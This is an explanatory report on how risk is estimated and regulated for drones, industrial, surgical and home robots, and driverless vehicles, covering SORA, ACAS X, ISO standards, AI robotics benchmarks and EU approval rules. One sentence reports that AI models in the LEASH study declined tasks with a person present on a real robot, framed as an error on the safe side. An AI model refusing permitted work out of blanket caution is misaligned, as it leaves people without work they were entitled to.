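4. A table combines the classes into a "specific assurance and integrity level", or SAIL.
5. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, such as crew training and maintenance.

The ground and air classes each set a minimum SAIL, and the operation gets the higher of the two:

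| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

Operations above class 7 need the kind of certification that crewed aircraft go through. Air class d alone puts an operation at the highest SAIL, regardless of how many people are below.

The operator must also consider the surrounding area, in case the drone flies away. This area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or 5 kilometres, whichever is farther. If many people live there, the drone may need a more reliable way of stopping at the boundary.

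### The calculation behind the classes

The ground risk table rests on a simple model:

$$\text{deaths per flight hour}=\lambda\times D\times A\times P(\text{death}\mid\text{hit})$$

Here λ is how often the drone goes out of control per hour, *D* is the number of people per square kilometre, and *A* is the area in which the falling drone would hit anyone standing there.

Suppose a drone goes out of control once in 10,000 hours, its impact area is 10 square metres, and anyone it hits dies. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, an average of 0.01 people are in the impact area. The expected number of deaths is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which equals SORA's limit. Over a city centre with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the expected number is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 20 times the limit.

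To compare this with SORA's classes, we need the failure rate that each SAIL allows. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* assumes that a SAIL II operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. According to a comment in an EASA consultation, the target is the same at every SAIL, and about 1,000 losses of control should lead to one death at SAIL III. This implies one loss of control per 1,000 hours at SAIL III. If the pattern continues, the limit is one in 10,000 hours at SAIL IV and one in 100,000 at SAIL V.

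The table below assumes a drone up to one metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second, no precautions, and airspace outside Class D.

| | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths per flight hour at the drone's actual failure rate | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SORA population band | under 5,000 | under 50,000 |
| Ground risk class | 5 | 6 |
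| SAIL | IV | V |
| Implied limit on losses of control per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected deaths per flight hour at that limit | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Evidence required for the design | EASA design verification report | EASA type certificate |

The city flight is 20 times as dangerous, but SORA requires a failure rate only ten times lower, because each population band is about ten times as wide as the one below it. Danger also varies within a class. A flight over 4,900 people per square kilometre would be in the same class as the suburban one but have nearly five times the expected deaths.

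The evidence required matters more to the operator than these factors. The city flight needs a type certificate, the kind of approval an airliner needs, so it may not be worth the cost. Precautions can reduce the evidence required. If buildings shelter most of the people below, each flight's risk score falls by a point. In quiet airspace, that moves the suburban flight down to SAIL III, where the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design.

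With shelter and the full two points for a parachute, even the city flight qualifies for SAIL II. The drone could then lose control once in 100 hours, and if the parachute prevented 99% of deaths, the expected deaths would still be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the parachute failed to open one time in ten, the expected deaths would be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. EASA therefore has good reason to require that its own engineers verify any parachute that receives full credit.

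### Who is actually below

The population figure is easy to look up but often wrong. EASA warns that maps based on census data may show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even if they are crowded by day. Suppose a business district has 400 residents per square kilometre but 15,000 people per square kilometre at lunchtime. Using the lunchtime figure instead of the census figure raises the small drone's ground risk class from 4 to 6, and the operation's SAIL from III to V.

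Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, calculated the risk of drone flights over part of Seoul from the people actually present instead of registered residents. During the day, the areas too dangerous to fly over clustered around commercial and business districts and differed from those identified with residential data. Oh and Yoon (2022), in *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations*, also found that the estimated risk depends strongly on how accurate the population density is.

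Authorities can require corrected maps, and operators can submit their own data if they find mistakes. But operators have more reason to report a map that shows too many people than one that shows too few.

Crowds are harder still, because maps average population density over each grid cell. For flights up to about 150 metres high, EASA suggests a 200-by-200-metre grid. If 1,500 people gather in a 100-by-100-metre square and the rest of the cell is empty, the density is 150,000 per square kilometre in the square but only 37,500 in the cell. Using the lower figure would put the flight one class too low, so operators have to check separately for outdoor events.

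Shelter also varies. A one-point credit for shelter is accurate if roofs protect about nine in ten of the people below. On a warm Saturday when half of them are outdoors, the danger is five times what the credit assumes.

A drone that glides into the ground can hit people along a long path, so it endangers a much larger area than one that drops steeply. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) let operators use a separate model for steep impacts, which can lower the ground risk class. During the consultation on the guidelines, one commenter objected that the assumptions about impact area aren't always conservative.

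### Failure rates that nobody has to demonstrate

The most uncertain input is how often a new drone will go out of control. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control, and few new designs have flown that much. Authorities using SORA infer the rate from the safety objectives that the operator meets, rather than requiring such a demonstration.

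This makes approval practical for small companies, but the inference depends on expert judgement. EASA describes the list of objectives as the accumulated experience of many experts, and says that the SAIL "is not quantitative". The same document says that each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate of losing control. Training crews and maintaining drones surely lower that rate, but the document gives no data showing that the objectives for SAIL IV reduce it to one in 10,000 hours.

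In the version of *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* that applied until October 2026, the UK Civil Aviation Authority said it was working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind the safety target. Meanwhile, it would assume that any application using the method met this target. An approval is therefore not evidence that a particular flight meets the target.

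Regulators could test the assumption at the lower levels fairly easily. If SAIL II operators together flew 10,000 hours, they should lose control fewer than about 100 times. A count of 300 would show that the objectives are too weak. Regulators could also send one application to several authorities and compare the classes they assign. The Seoul studies examine only the population data, but assessors could easily disagree on other points. Where no suitable map exists, for example, an assessor may have to decide whether a district consists of "mostly large multistorey buildings" or of apartment complexes and houses, and the answer changes the ground risk class by one.

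SORA also assesses each operation separately, and its target is a rate per flight hour. If several companies together flew 500,000 hours a year over one city, they could all meet the target and still kill one person every two years on average.

### Simulating encounters between aircraft

To estimate the risk of collisions in the air, engineers can build a statistical model of the traffic, called an encounter model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers use these models to test the collision-warning systems TCAS, which airliners must now carry, and ACAS X, its successor.

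Researchers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, then fitted two Bayesian networks. One gives the probability of each starting situation, including the aircraft's heights and speeds, and the other gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. A computer can sample from both networks to generate millions of realistic encounters. Where air traffic controllers are involved, the model generates both aircraft's paths together, because a controller who turns one aircraft may also turn the other.

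Engineers then simulate each encounter with and without the warning system, and count near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Such events are rare, so they use importance sampling. The main result is the risk ratio, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{near-collision}\mid i,\text{ with system})}{\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{near-collision}\mid i,\text{ without system})}$$

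where *w_i* is the weight of encounter *i*. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations put the risk ratio of TCAS at about 1/8 when one aircraft has it, and 1/62 when both have it and follow its advice.

A warning system can also cause near-collisions by sending an aircraft into the path of another it would have missed. For this reason, *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which applies the same measure to pilots who avoid each other by sight, reports one ratio for near-collisions that avoidance failed to prevent and another for those it caused. If avoidance causes many near-collisions, that suggests the avoidance logic is itself a hazard in some conditions.

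To get a collision rate for a particular place, an analyst multiplies the risk ratio by the local encounter rate and two further probabilities:

$$\text{collisions per hour}=\text{encounters per hour}\times P(\text{near-collision}\mid\text{encounter})\times\text{risk ratio}\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{near-collision})$$

Suppose a drone has one encounter per 1,000 hours, and one encounter in 50 would become a near-collision if nobody reacted. If the risk ratio is 1/8 and one near-collision in ten ends in a collision (an upper estimate from Katz and colleagues), the drone would have 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, two and a half times SORA's limit for uncontrolled airspace. In a valley with a fifth as many encounters, the same drone would have 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, which is within the limit.

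SORA uses an air risk class instead of an encounter rate. EASA describes the class as qualitative and warns that the real danger in a particular place could be very different. Katz and colleagues report that private and other general aviation aircraft in the United States have about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours. The drone target of one per 10 million is two and a half times as strict.

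### How ACAS X reached approval

TCAS follows written rules, while ACAS X looks up the best action in a table. A computer calculated the table in advance, penalizing collisions more heavily than needless alarms. Engineers spent 15 months adjusting the system and rerunning the simulations.

They also flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns for the airliner version, to check the simulation against reality and to find problems, much like the paired trials of robots described earlier. These were far too few to measure a collision risk, and Katz and colleagues say that such tests aren't meant to. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which revealed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes. After independent groups had also evaluated the system, standards bodies in the United States and Europe agreed on the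 required performance. Regulators approved equipment only after that.

This is a much stronger basis for approval than SORA provides, but it takes years and relies on plenty of data about existing traffic.

### New airspace and new aircraft

The designers of TCAS assumed the aircraft performance and traffic density of the 1990s. As airspace became more crowded, the system gave more unnecessary alarms, especially near busy airports.

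The gap is larger for drones. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, explain that the older US encounter models covered only heights above 500 feet, so they couldn't be used to assess small drones properly, which mostly fly lower. Newer models use the positions that aircraft broadcast and cover heights down to 50 feet.

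Underhill and Weinert generated a million flight paths from each model and measured how closely the models agreed. The old radar model and the new helicopter models agreed 88% to 95% on how aircraft accelerate, climb and turn, but only 50% on the combination of height and type of airspace. More than half of the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with under a quarter for every other aircraft type. The old model was therefore a good guide to how aircraft manoeuvre at low altitudes, but not to where they fly. The researchers concluded that the models are not interchangeable.

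These models don't estimate how often encounters happen in a given region or period. A developer could use the best available model to calculate a precise risk ratio and still not know the collision rate over a particular town.

The risk ratio can also vary by location. Suppose a drone's avoidance system cuts the risk by a factor of 20 for aircraft that carry transponders, but can't detect gliders that lack them. If these gliders account for 5% of the risk, the risk ratio is about 0.10. Near a gliding club, where they account for 40%, it is 0.43. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to model new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, in which case researchers have to rely on expert knowledge.

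### When AI flies the aircraft

SORA's ground risk class is the same whether a person or an AI system flies the drone. AI affects the rest of the calculation, because it changes how often the drone loses control and how well it avoids other aircraft. EASA provides extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience, which would cover many AI pilots. The extra guidance is sensible because the safety objectives reflect experience with older designs.

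Researchers have compressed the large table used by ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, into a neural network. Verification software can then check some properties of the network for every possible input, for example that it always recommends climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Such proofs cover only the properties someone thought to specify. Katz and colleagues regard the approval of ACAS X's table as a significant step towards accepting complex decision-making systems, but expect that neural networks will need new approval processes.

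### What the rules ask for

European rules start from a numerical target but mainly require the operator to provide a risk class and supporting evidence. Where an objective requires only low assurance, the operator declares that the drone or crew meets it. For medium assurance, the operator must usually also supply evidence, and for high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints must verify the claim. An operator may calculate the ground risk from the underlying model instead of using the table.

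An EU authority can also approve flights without naming each location, if the operator has good enough procedures for assessing new ones. The British text allows this only while the pilot can see the drone. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the approval lists the areas, and the operator can't add others without permission. This gives the British regulator a chance to catch a bad population estimate before the flight, but operators have to submit more applications.

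The United States has no general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, so operators need individual permission from the FAA. Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in 2025, would replace much of this permission system. Limits on flights over people would depend on population density, and manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 8 December that the final version was still under federal review, five months after its submission.

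## What evidence exists for robots in factories, hospitals and homes?

Machinery safety, like the European drone rules, sorts dangers into classes. The central standard is ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a machine's controls that keep people safe, such as the switch that stops a robot arm when someone opens the gate in its fence. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* lists what an engineer has to rate: how badly the machine could injure someone, how often or how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid the harm. The ratings lead through a branching diagram, the risk graph, to a required performance level from a to e. Certifico, a machinery safety website, reproduces the graph, which amounts to this table:

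| Injury | Exposure | Harm avoidable | Harm scarcely avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Each level limits how often the safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is once per million hours on average at level d and once per ten million hours at level e.

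According to TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), exposure to a hazard is frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or takes up more than 5% of the machine's operating time. An engineer without data has to choose "frequent".

### One robot cell through the risk graph

Suppose a robot arm stacks crates inside a fence, and a worker goes in to clear jams. Opening the gate should stop the arm. A blow from the arm could kill, so the potential injury is serious. The arm also moves too fast to dodge, which is enough to make the harm scarcely avoidable according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the German accident insurers. A lack of room to escape or a danger that is hard to notice would also be enough.

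The worker enters six times in an eight-hour shift and stays three minutes each time. The total is 18 minutes, below the limit of 24, so exposure is "seldom or short" and the gate needs level d. The jams double before Christmas, which raises exposure to 36 minutes and the required level to e. This makes the requirement ten times stricter, although an increase from one minute to 23 would not have changed it. The company could return to level d by slowing the arm enough for the worker to step aside, but the speed limit would then be a safety function too.

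The graph leaves out the probability of the dangerous event. DGUV explains that engineers normally assume the event will occur. They may lower the required level by one step if they can justify a low probability, but the 2023 edition of the standard no longer explains how to estimate that probability.

Assuming the worst is reasonable for a gate, because with six entries a shift, someone will walk in an average of about 80 minutes after the switch fails. Workers will therefore meet a moving arm about as often as the switch fails unnoticed, whether they enter six times a shift or twelve. But the method produces no hazard probability that anyone could later compare with events. Bornemann, Froese and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Probabilities in Safety of Machinery*. They say the standard uses theoretical probabilities of single events, when design engineers would find relative frequencies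 easier to understand and to check against statistics.

### Who has to assess the cell

The robot's maker can't do this assessment alone, because the maker doesn't know what the arm will carry or who will stand beside it. Part 2 of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), therefore covers the finished installation, while Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for system integrators, the firms that build robots into working cells (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). A factory that assembles its own cell takes on the integrator's duties (Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*).

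Each robot cell needs its own assessment because the danger of a load doesn't depend only on its size. ISO notes that a small hot metal bolt can be harmful, while a large box of paper tissues can be harmless. The 2025 edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that can safely work beside people is no longer safe once someone fits it with a blade.

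Part 2 also sets its own performance requirements for safety functions, which take precedence over the general graph. Part 2 applies only where the public has no access and the people present are working adults. It does not cover medical, healthcare or household uses.

### Surgical robots and ISO 14971

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. An annex splits the probability in two:

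$$P(\text{harm})=P_1\times P_2$$

*P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, meaning that someone is exposed to a hazard. *P*₂ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. For example, a piece of a surgical instrument breaking off inside a patient is a hazardous situation, and an injury caused by that piece is harm. *P*₁ therefore combines exposure and the conditional failure probability, which are otherwise treated separately in this subject.

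Surgical robots are one of the few types of robot with both published incident reports and a count of uses. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The rate of injuries and deaths was about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

About 14% of the reports involved an injury or death. Taking this as *P*₂ gives a *P*₁ of about 0.6% per procedure. But hospitals have less reason to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If they reported every injury but only a tenth of the harmless malfunctions, the true *P*₂ would be 1.7% and the true *P*₁ about 5%, though their product, the probability of harm, would stay the same. Incident reports can therefore give a fair estimate of harm even when they greatly underestimate how often the danger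 arises.

The safety record of the same kind of robot also varied with theKind of surgery. Injuries, deaths and switches to another surgical technique were 2.2 times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynaecology and urology. Harder operations and sicker patients probably explain part of the difference, but a hospital that used the overall average for a new heart surgery programme would still underestimate the risk. Surgeons steered these robots, so the study doesn't show how an AI system would perform.

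### Hospital couriers

There is less published data on robots that move around hospitals by themselves. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite Diligent Robotics' claim that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries. If none of those deliveries had seriously injured anyone, the rule of three would put the rate of serious injuries below 2.4 per million deliveries. That bound would apply to the average hospital, not to one with narrow corridors and many confused patients.

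Eide and Holt, whose company is developing its own certification scheme, propose that each robot earn permission for one task at one site. For a task such as delivering meals in a care home, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needed help four times as often as the limit permits would still have a 9% chance of passing. They describe the thresholds as unvalidated proposals. Their rule that evidence from an institution doesn't count towards use in a private home is more persuasive, since a home has no trained staff and may have toddlers.

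### Injury records without hours

For most robots, there isn't even a count of how often they are used. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years of federal records, but that count can't be converted to a risk per hour without knowing how many hours workers spent near robots. Hospitals and safety agencies record injuries but not safe encounters, and companies seldom publish their robots' operating hours.

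Injury records show what can go wrong. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects about 500,000 cases a year, each with a short description, from roughly 100 hospital emergency departments. Very few involve robots, but a home robot will meet many of the same dangers, such as a three-year-old who has put his grandmother's pill in his mouth.

### ASIMOV-2.0, a test built from injury reports

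Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned these descriptions into a benchmark for AI models called ASIMOV-2.0. One AI model wrote scenarios based on the 2023 reports, another criticised them, and image and video generators illustrated some of them. Five people answered the questions about each text scenario and each video, and the researchers dropped cases on which they disagreed too much. The benchmark has three parts:

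- **Injury** has 319 written scenarios. The model names the likely injury, rates its severity and judges whether a proposed action would help.
- **Video** has 287 clips of five to ten seconds, 94 of which show a realistic injury. The model also picks the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints** has 164 images, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model points to objects it may handle, and pointing at a forbidden one is a violation.

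Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best model scored 74% at judging the effect of an action. Models recognised dangers less well in video than in text. In a test of whether models obeyed constraints, violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Further training on only 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate.

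These models are now old. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer robot-planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor.

Even a perfectly measured benchmark score does not give a hazard rate. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the types of injury so that common ones wouldn't dominate, which removed the information about frequency. The original reports didn't include hours of exposure either. A situation that a model gets wrong on the benchmark may come up daily in one home and never in another.

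How often an alarm is right also depends on the share of cases that are dangerous. Suppose a model raises the alarm in 90% of dangerous clips and 10% of safe ones. In the benchmark, where a third of the clips are dangerous, about 81% of its alarms would be right. In a home where one clip in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be right, and the family would soon switch the model off.

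Eide and Holt overstate the results in another way. They describe a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin, and cite the violation rates as proof that leading models fail in such cases. But the constraints test measured whether models pointed at the wrong objects in pictures, not whether they would hand out medicine.

### ROBOGATE, a map of failures

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, simulated more than 40,000 attempts by robot arms to pick up an object and put it down. The simulations varied conditions such as the object's weight, the number of obstacles and errors in the arm's joints. For the Franka Panda arm, they also varied the object's size, shape and slipperiness. After 10,000 trials spread evenly across the Franka's conditions, Kim ran another 10,000 under conditions where success and failure were both common, to find the boundary between them.

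| Arm | Successful attempts, evenly spread trials |
|---|---|
| UR5e | 74.3% |
| UR10e | 61.6% |
| Franka Panda | 33.3% |
| UR3e | 9.6% |

The percentages depend on the choice of conditions. The Franka succeeded in under 10% of trials with the most slippery objects and over 70% with the least slippery. If 90% of a factory's parts were like the least slippery objects and 10% like the most slippery, the success rate would be roughly 64%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 16%. An integrator could use Kim's map to estimate failures at a site, but would first need to know how often the site handles each kind of object. The trials included no people, and a "collision" meant contact with another object.

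Kim offers a formula for the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

Here *m* is the object's mass in kilograms. For a 1 kg object the formula gives 0.82, although the paper states 0.62. The guidelines also set the operating limit at the 50% point, but few factories would accept an arm that fails half the time.

To pass ROBOGATE's test, a robot must succeed in at least 92% of attempts, drop no more than 3% of objects and have no collisions, among other conditions. Kim writes that the thresholds come from industrial safety standards but does not show how. Having no collisions in the test's 68 scenarios shows only that a robot's collision rate is probably below 4.4%. A separate score out of 100 combines success, speed and collisions. One AI model earned 49 points without picking up anything, largely because it was quick and hit nothing.

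That model, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in the simulator that matched its training, but in none of the 68 scenarios in Kim's simulator. Six other AI models also scored zero, while a conventional program succeeded every time. Kim concludes that academic benchmarks don't predict readiness for industry. The warning is fair, but a score of zero for every AI model, even in easy scenarios, could also come from a fault in how the test converted their outputs into movements. The conventional program's success wouldn't rule out such a fault if the program bypassed that step. Kim has not yet compared the map with a real arm.

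Moving from simulation to hardware can change a model's decisions as well as how well it grips objects. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks with a person present. On the real robot, every model tested except Grok 4.7 declined both such tasks without moving the arm, which was at least an error on the safe side.

### Humanoids in warehouses and homes

Humanoid robots are already on sale. Eide and Holt report that Agility Robotics' Digit robots are working in logistics and that 1X is shipping NEO, a two-legged robot for the home. Google DeepMind supplies AI models that can control humanoids, including Apptronik's Apollo 2 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

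Google DeepMind's public documents describe safety features and limits on use, but not how many times per 1,000 hours a humanoid will meet a hazard such as a child underfoot. Hansen and Xu write that the planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind adds that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the robotics models in healthcare, transport or other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Taken literally, this would rule out many jobs in which a heavy humanoid works near people.

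Standards for such robots are incomplete. ISO 13482, on personal care robots, dates from 2014, before today's AI models existed. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Cutting the power, the usual emergency response in a factory, can make a two-legged robot fall on someone nearby. In September 2026 Eide and Holt listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, an early stage.

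### What European law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed it.

Under the regulation, an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", even if the maker follows the relevant standards. The maker's risk assessment must cover dangers that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

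The regulation requires an independent assessment only if the safety function itself learns. If a learned program chooses the arm's movements but an ordinary switch stops the arm when the gate opens, the requirement doesn't apply. It's debatable whether the wording covers a model that learned during development but no longer changes. The regulation requires makers to assess risk, but it doesn't specify how to estimate exposure at a particular site.

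### Can existing standards certify a learned controller?

Kim finds that the industrial robot standards give little guidance on validating learned behaviour. Eide and Holt object that standards cover forces and emergency stops but not whether a robot refuses tasks when it should. DGUV confirms that the software chapter of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI, which supports part of this criticism.

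Engineers calculate a performance level mainly from how often components fail and how well the system detects faults, but a learned controller can fail even when no component is broken. Demonstrating performance level d by testing instead would require three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

Safety engineers can certify something simpler than the controller. In the crate-stacking cell, a learned program can plan every movement while the gate switch keeps its level d rating. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes this arrangement and also discusses AI inside safety functions. It gives guidance but sets no requirements.

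Response times support the engineers' approach. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests whether language models that direct a humanoid obey rules such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. Another rule requires the robot to stop when its camera disconnects, and for this the test allows half a second for messages to reach a cloud service and return. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, whereas a conventional monitor on the robot could react almost at once.

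This answer works for dangers that a simple sensor can measure, such as distance, speed and force. It is much weaker in homes and hospitals, where the danger may depend on which object the robot hands to which person. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) considers a humanoid that puts cans on tables in a kindergarten. A running child could bump a table and knock a can off, so the paper requires the robot to place every can at least 10 centimetres from the edge. The rule is easy to state and to check in a simulator, but on the real robot a trained model has to find the edge, so the safeguard again depends on a learned component. The paper lists the ways a can might hurt a child but gives no figure for how often children bump into tables.

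## What must the maker of a driverless vehicle show before release?

None of the main vehicle regulations expressly requires a maker to estimate how often its vehicle will meet a dangerous condition in a particular town. European Union law comes closest, because it requires the maker to set a limit on risk, compare the vehicle with human drivers in similar conditions, and support the assumptions behind its test scenarios with evidence. The UN rules approved in June 2026 rely on a safety case and set no numerical limit.

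### The EU's comparison with human drivers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A vehicle model needs type approval before it can be sold. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Makers must show that the driving systems are free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than human-driven vehicles pose when doing similar transport work in similar situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

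This definition ties the standard to a place. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If injury crashes were the measure of risk, a vehicle with 3 per million miles in both cities would meet the EU definition in San Francisco and fail it in Phoenix. But if its maker declared a single ODD covering both cities and divided the fleet's miles equally between them, the human benchmark would be 4.33 and the vehicle would pass in both. A maker can therefore change the result by redrawing the boundary of the ODD.

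Ordinary crash records include drunk and speeding drivers, so a vehicle can beat the human average without driving especially well. Makers must also take into account data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles when they set their limits, which would give a stricter comparison. The regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give each benchmark.

### The limit in the footnote

The maker sets its own acceptance criteria and derives test targets from them to evaluate the residual risk for the ODD. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which the Commission derived from EU accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This figure is only "indicative", so the maker may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

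The figure is also the same for the whole EU, even though the definition of unreasonable risk depends on the ODD. In a very safe town, vehicles that meet the figure could still cause more deaths than human drivers do. Because the figure is an hourly rate, faster vehicles must cause fewer deaths per kilometre to meet it. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h could cause 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres and still meet it, while a lorry averaging 90 km/h could cause only 1.1.

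The EU's small-series scheme lets a maker register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year for most uses. If 1,500 vehicles each worked 16 hours a day and caused deaths at exactly the indicative rate, they would cause about 0.9 deaths a year. Demonstrating that rate requires 30 million hours without a death, which would take these vehicles more than three years. A maker who adopts the rate before release must therefore rely mostly on simulation and argument to show that its vehicles meet it.

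### Evidence for the test scenarios

The regulation also contains pass-or-fail requirements that take no account of how often a situation occurs. One concerns cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here *v*_rel is the speed at which the vehicle is approaching the other one, β is its maximum deceleration (6 m/s² if all passengers are seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the result is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

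A vehicle that barely meets this requirement may hit a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same closing speed. If drivers cut in that sharply ten times as often in one city as in another, the vehicle will have about ten times as many of these crashes in the first city, even though its test result is the same for both.

The requirements for pedestrians leave a similar gap. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at 5 km/h or less, which excludes most running children. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The requirement to avoid a collision therefore doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van, who is both hidden and moving too fast. The number of such children in a district affects how dangerous the district is, but it doesn't affect this part of the approval.

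Makers must therefore add their own scenarios to cover foreseeable critical situations in the ODD. They can derive these scenarios from recorded data or from expert analysis of what could go wrong. An appendix suggests listing everything the vehicle may encounter, such as cyclists, animals, shopping carts and school-zone signs, and how each could interact with it.

To run a scenario, the maker has to choose values, such as how fast a pedestrian walks or how closely a car cuts in. The maker must support these assumptions with evidence, for example from data collection, crash records or studies of driving behaviour, and the values should extend beyond those already in databases. This requirement is the closest the regulation comes to requiring local exposure data, but it concerns what the scenarios look like more than how often they happen. A maker could show that pedestrians in its simulator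 walk at realistic speeds without showing how many real pedestrians will step into the road.

The application must include the acceptance criteria, the choice of scenarios, the test results and the "uncertainty of the results". An authority could use the uncertainty requirement to request an uncertainty interval for each exposure figure, although exposure doesn't appear on the form.

### What changed in 2026

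*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026. Its main purpose was to prepare for the sale of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. It left the definition of unreasonable risk and the footnote unchanged.

For these cars, the amendment replaces the cut-in formula and the pedestrian thresholds with a requirement to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that is in their path or entering it. This is realistic only because the cars move slowly. The maker sets a maximum speed to suit the car park, up to a limit of 30 km/h. Tests include placing the smallest person the system can detect behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

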